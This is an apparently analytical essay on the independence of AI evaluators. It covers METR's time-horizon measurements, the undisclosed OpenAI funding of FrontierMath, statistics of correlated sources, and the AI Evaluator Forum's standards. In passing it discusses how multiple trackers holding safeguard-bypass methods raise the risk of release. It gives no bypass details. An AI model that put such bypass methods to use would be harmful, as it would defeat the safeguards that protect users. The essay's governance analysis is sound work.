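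A company might want such a figure to be high, because evidence of rapid automation could attract investors, or low, because the same evidence could show that the company had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. METR's November report on Anthropic was an improvement because METR analysed the evidence itself, but most of that evidence came from Anthropic.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows how a benchmark can look independent when it isn't. Epoch AI announced this set of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed. To prevent leaks, they signed confidentiality agreements and could not discuss the problems by email or use common online editing tools. The first four versions of the accompanying paper did not mention OpenAI.

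On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it said had scored just over 25% on the benchmark. According to Fortune (2025), earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%. A fifth version of the paper, with a note thanking OpenAI for its support, appeared the same day as the announcement.

An Epoch AI contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors had not known about the funding. The contractor thought most of them believed that only Epoch AI would see the questions and run the test. In the contractor's view, they should have known when deciding whether to help that their work might be used to improve an AI company's models.

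Epoch AI later set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. After the investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems. It owned them and could see all the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI was holding back. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the commissioned problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

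Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in the LessWrong discussion. He wrote that the contract had specifically prevented Epoch AI from revealing who funded the work, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. The later clarification states that the contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both can be true, since Epoch AI had told some contributors about a company's funding without naming OpenAI. But the contract would then excuse Epoch AI only for withholding OpenAI's name, not for failing to tell every contributor that an AI company was paying.

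Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the FrontierMath problems. Commenters asked for a written promise, although one contributor doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI kept it. Commenters also pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it. If OpenAI ran the benchmark on many small experimental models, it could keep the designs that scored best. Epoch AI's test of a finished model would be much less useful for choosing designs, because it gives one score at the end. OpenAI has reportedly denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o3.

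The 50 problems with hidden solutions were meant to verify OpenAI's score, but they were not ready. Besiroglu said the set allowed independent checks, while Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the team was still developing it. Glazer personally believed the score, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had done its own test (quoted in The Decoder). Even the complete set would give only a rough estimate, because with 50 problems, the 95% margin of error for a model that scores 25% is about 12 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish o3 from earlier models, but not to confirm its exact score.

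Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to disclose both publicly. The promise addresses the secrecy, but OpenAI's ownership of the commissioned questions also made independent checking difficult. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. Another group of mathematicians might have found some of these errors sooner, but it would have needed OpenAI's permission to read the commissioned questions.

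### Four ways to check a measurement

The easiest check is to refit the same data with different statistics. METR publishes its test results, so anyone with the skill can do this. In May 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute calculated from METR's data that the 80% time horizon was doubling about every four months. Refitting can expose a mistake like the one METR corrected in March, but it can't reveal that someone chose unrepresentative tasks or misjudged how long they take.

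A rerun repeats the tests themselves. METR did this when it replaced its own test software with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, GPT-4o's fell from 9 to 6, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. The changes were well within the error ranges, and METR concluded that the software had made little difference overall. Without METR's help, an outside group could rerun only the public tasks.

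Testing models on new tasks is a stronger check than reusing old ones, even when the same organisation writes the new tasks. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but with very different time horizons. For tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. These results support the claim of rapid growth, but they are also a reason not to treat a software horizon as a measure of AI in general.

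An organisation with its own tasks, staff and money provides the strongest check. It can find mistakes that the first organisation's researchers all make, and it has no reason to protect their reputation.

| Check | What changes | What it could reveal | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit | The statistics | A faulty curve or error range | Unrepresentative tasks and wrong human times |
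| Rerun | The test runs, and perhaps the software | Faulty software, poor instructions to the model, and luck | Unrepresentative tasks and wrong human times |
| New tasks from the same organisation | The tasks | Results that depend on a few unusual tasks | Habits and beliefs that its staff share |
| New tasks, staff and funding | Nearly everything except the AI models | Most of the mistakes above | Mistakes common to the whole field |

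### How much a second source adds

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much correlated sources are worth. Suppose *n* sources estimate the same quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two. If *r* is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if *r* is 1, all the sources make the same error. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many fully independent ones:

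effective number of sources = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · *r*)

Two sources count as about 1.1 independent sources (2 / 1.8) when *r* is 0.8, and about 1.7 (2 / 1.2) when *r* is 0.2.

| Number of sources | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

Two nearly independent trackers are therefore more informative than ten that copy each other's methods. However many trackers there are, the effective number of independent sources can't exceed 1 / *r*, which is 1.25 when *r* is 0.8.

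The gain in accuracy is still modest. METR's error range is often a factor of two in each direction. If a second source had errors of the same size, averaging the two on a logarithmic scale would reduce that factor to 1.9 at *r* = 0.8 and 1.7 at *r* = 0.2. A second source is probably more valuable as a warning. If two nearly independent trackers differ by a factor of five, at least one has probably made a mistake, and both can look for it. Readers learn very little when two trackers with highly correlated errors agree.

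Nobody appears to have measured *r* for any pair of AI trackers, but it can be roughly estimated for some pairs. It would be close to 1 between METR's own results and the UK AI Security Institute's calculation from METR's data, because the Institute used METR's tasks, human times and test runs, so the two could differ only in their statistics.

The institute's own cyber tasks are a much better check. Its staff wrote the simulated attack on a company network, for example, and the British government paid for the work. Some of the institute's errors would still be correlated with METR's. METR also tests cybersecurity, runs its tests on the institute's software, and receives money from the institute. Both organisations estimate how long a person would need for tasks that nobody has timed, and both test models whose developers train them heavily on programming. If that training makes models look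 better on neat test problems than in real work, both sets of results will be too high. The institute's tasks also cover a narrower subject than METR's, so a different growth rate would not prove METR wrong.

The formula leaves out how reliable each source is. A careless tracker could make the average worse even if its errors were unrelated to the other source's. A government comparing two estimates would still have to look at how each organisation produced its estimate.

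### What more publishers would cost

Good measurements are expensive. One of the researchers behind METR's chart said the team did the minimum work needed for a sound result because creating tasks and timing people on them cost so much. Measuring near-perfect reliability would cost far more. The researcher estimated that finding the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* guessed that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. AVERI was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder.

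Cheaper methods may help. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests using AI models to judge how hard tasks are, or studying data from ordinary work. Such methods would have different weaknesses from METR's, which is useful in a second source. But many of the results would not be measured in hours of human work, so comparing them with METR's would take some effort.

A second tracker would also give developers another test to optimise for. One commenter in the FrontierMath discussion argued that difficult, high-quality benchmarks are much scarcer than training data and more important for improving models. If so, selling the tracker's problems to a developer, as Epoch AI did with its own, could do real harm. The tracker could avoid most of this by keeping its tasks private and testing only finished models.

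More publishers would also bring more publicity. An investor who doubts METR's chart might be convinced by a second chart with the same slope, even if both came from the same data. If the charts disagreed, readers could quote whichever one suited them. If the first chart attracts money into AI, as some people worry, a second would probably attract more, but less than the first did, because the main message would no longer be new.

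The most serious objection concerns hazardous details. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the problem. Suppose several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, and each judges imperfectly whether it would do good. The action happens if even one of them approves it, so the decision falls to whoever overestimates its value most. The group will therefore act too often, even if each member is as careful as a sole decision-maker would be.

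Suppose *n* trackers hold the same dangerous item, such as a way around a model's safeguards, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly releasing it. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for five trackers and 40% for ten.

Unrelated errors make the average of several trackers' measurements of a trend more accurate, but they also make it more likely that at least one tracker will misjudge whether to release a dangerous detail when each decides separately. If all five trackers relied on the same judgement, the risk would stay at 5%, the same as for a single tracker.

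The objection from the unilateralist's curse applies to few of the trackers' publications. If five organisations publish a doubling time and one of them overestimates how useful it is, nobody is harmed. The curse matters for biology test questions, working attacks and unfixed weaknesses, but only if several trackers have them.

### Measuring separately and deciding together

Trackers could keep their measurements separate but agree on how to release dangerous details. Suppose five trackers voted on each hazardous item and a majority had to approve its release. If each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving an item, the chance of a wrong release would be about 0.1%, compared with 23% if any tracker could release it alone. Requiring all five to agree would make wrong releases rarer still, but would give each tracker a veto. If each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting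 to a useful item, the group would block 23% of useful items.

Real trackers would do worse than these figures suggest, because staff who share a background are likely to misjudge the same items. Voting on every chart would also be slow, and it would let a cautious majority stop a tracker from publishing an unwelcome result. The trackers should therefore limit joint decisions to a short, published list of hazardous categories and leave each tracker free to publish ordinary results without the others' approval.

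Some government institutes have started to agree on such categories. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends being as transparent as possible by default and, where feasible, giving enough detail for other evaluators to repeat a test. It makes an exception for material such as datasets on chemical, biological or cyber weapons and methods for bypassing safeguards, according to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute. But participants in a discussion reported by the UK institute thought it was still unsettled what evaluators should share.

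Private replication would solve part of the problem for tests that nobody can publish. One tracker would lend its questions to a second, which would run them and report publicly whether it got the same result. METR and the UK AI Security Institute use the same software, so they could probably do this with little technical work. The second team might find faulty questions, like the many that Epoch AI had to correct. But because it would be using the same questions, its errors would be closely related to the first team's. Each extra copy of the questions could also leak. For the most dangerous material, one replication by a security institute would probably be enough.

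### The AI Evaluator Forum's rules

The AI Evaluator Forum has done the most to define independence from AI companies. Transluce's *Governance* explains that Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, founded and chairs the forum. METR helped launch it, and it now has 12 members. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard with a checklist of the minimum conditions for an independent evaluation.

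The Forum's September 2026 letter adds conditions for evaluators who work inside a company. The company must not own or govern the evaluation organisation, or do other significant business with it. No payment or reward may depend on the findings, and the evaluators must keep full editorial control. Epoch AI's arrangement with OpenAI for FrontierMath would probably have failed the condition on other business. METR, which takes no money from AI companies, seems to meet that condition, though it still depends on them for access.

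Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the Forum, thinks the rules are too weak. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he imagines a man who co-founds an AI company with his sister. The man gives her his shares, leaves, and starts an organisation that evaluates the company. Their father, whom they asked to invest in the company, funds the evaluator through his charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a highly paid job.

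Bak-Coleman uses the example to show several gaps in AEF-1. He argues that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. AEF-1 also can't prevent an evaluator from softening a report in the hope that the company will invite it back. Adding questions to a form would easily close the first two gaps. The third is harder to close, because an evaluator can worry about losing access even if the company says nothing.

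*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), a paper on evaluators inside companies, suggests rotating them to reduce bias from familiarity. Fixed terms could also reduce evaluators' fear of losing access, because an evaluator who knows that the contract will end in two years has less to gain from pleasing the company. However, each new team has to learn how the company works.

Bak-Coleman (2026) also complains, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, that many of the Forum's members share donors and staff. He gives the example of Rajiv Dattani, who sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of Guidelight, another organisation he discusses, once advised OpenAI and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. Bak-Coleman dismisses warnings that AI could destroy humanity as "crank claims", so he has little sympathy with many of these organisations'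 aims. The connections are a good reason to expect related errors, though they don't show that anyone changed a result. People who move between the same few organisations are likely to worry about the same dangers and choose similar tests.

The Forum's conditions on ownership and payment make evaluators more independent of AI companies, but don't make them independent of each other. The Forum could ask members to publish a short statement with each result, listing the funders, tasks, data and software they share with other trackers. Readers could then judge whether two matching estimates are independent enough to count as separate evidence.

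Changing who pays evaluators would do more to make them independent. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund for assessments, because philanthropic money is unpredictable and insufficient. It suggests that the companies' own Frontier Model Forum start the fund. An evaluator would then depend less on one company, but still on the industry. A levy that a government collected and distributed would avoid dependence on the industry, but evaluators would then depend on the government.

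In September 2026, California's governor signed one law that sets standards for independent verification organisations and another that creates a registry of evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state legislator behind both, pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, which can create a conflict of interest (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026)).

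The evaluators least like METR may have the most trouble getting access to models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that most evaluators are in well-resourced places and few come from the Global South. Developers decide who may examine their models, and researchers who test them without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. A university group in Nairobi with its own tasks and local funding could test public models if the companies promised not to penalise good-faith research. Its results would probably add more to METR's chart than those of another California nonprofit with the same donors. But it could not check a company's claims about an unreleased model unless the company gave it access.
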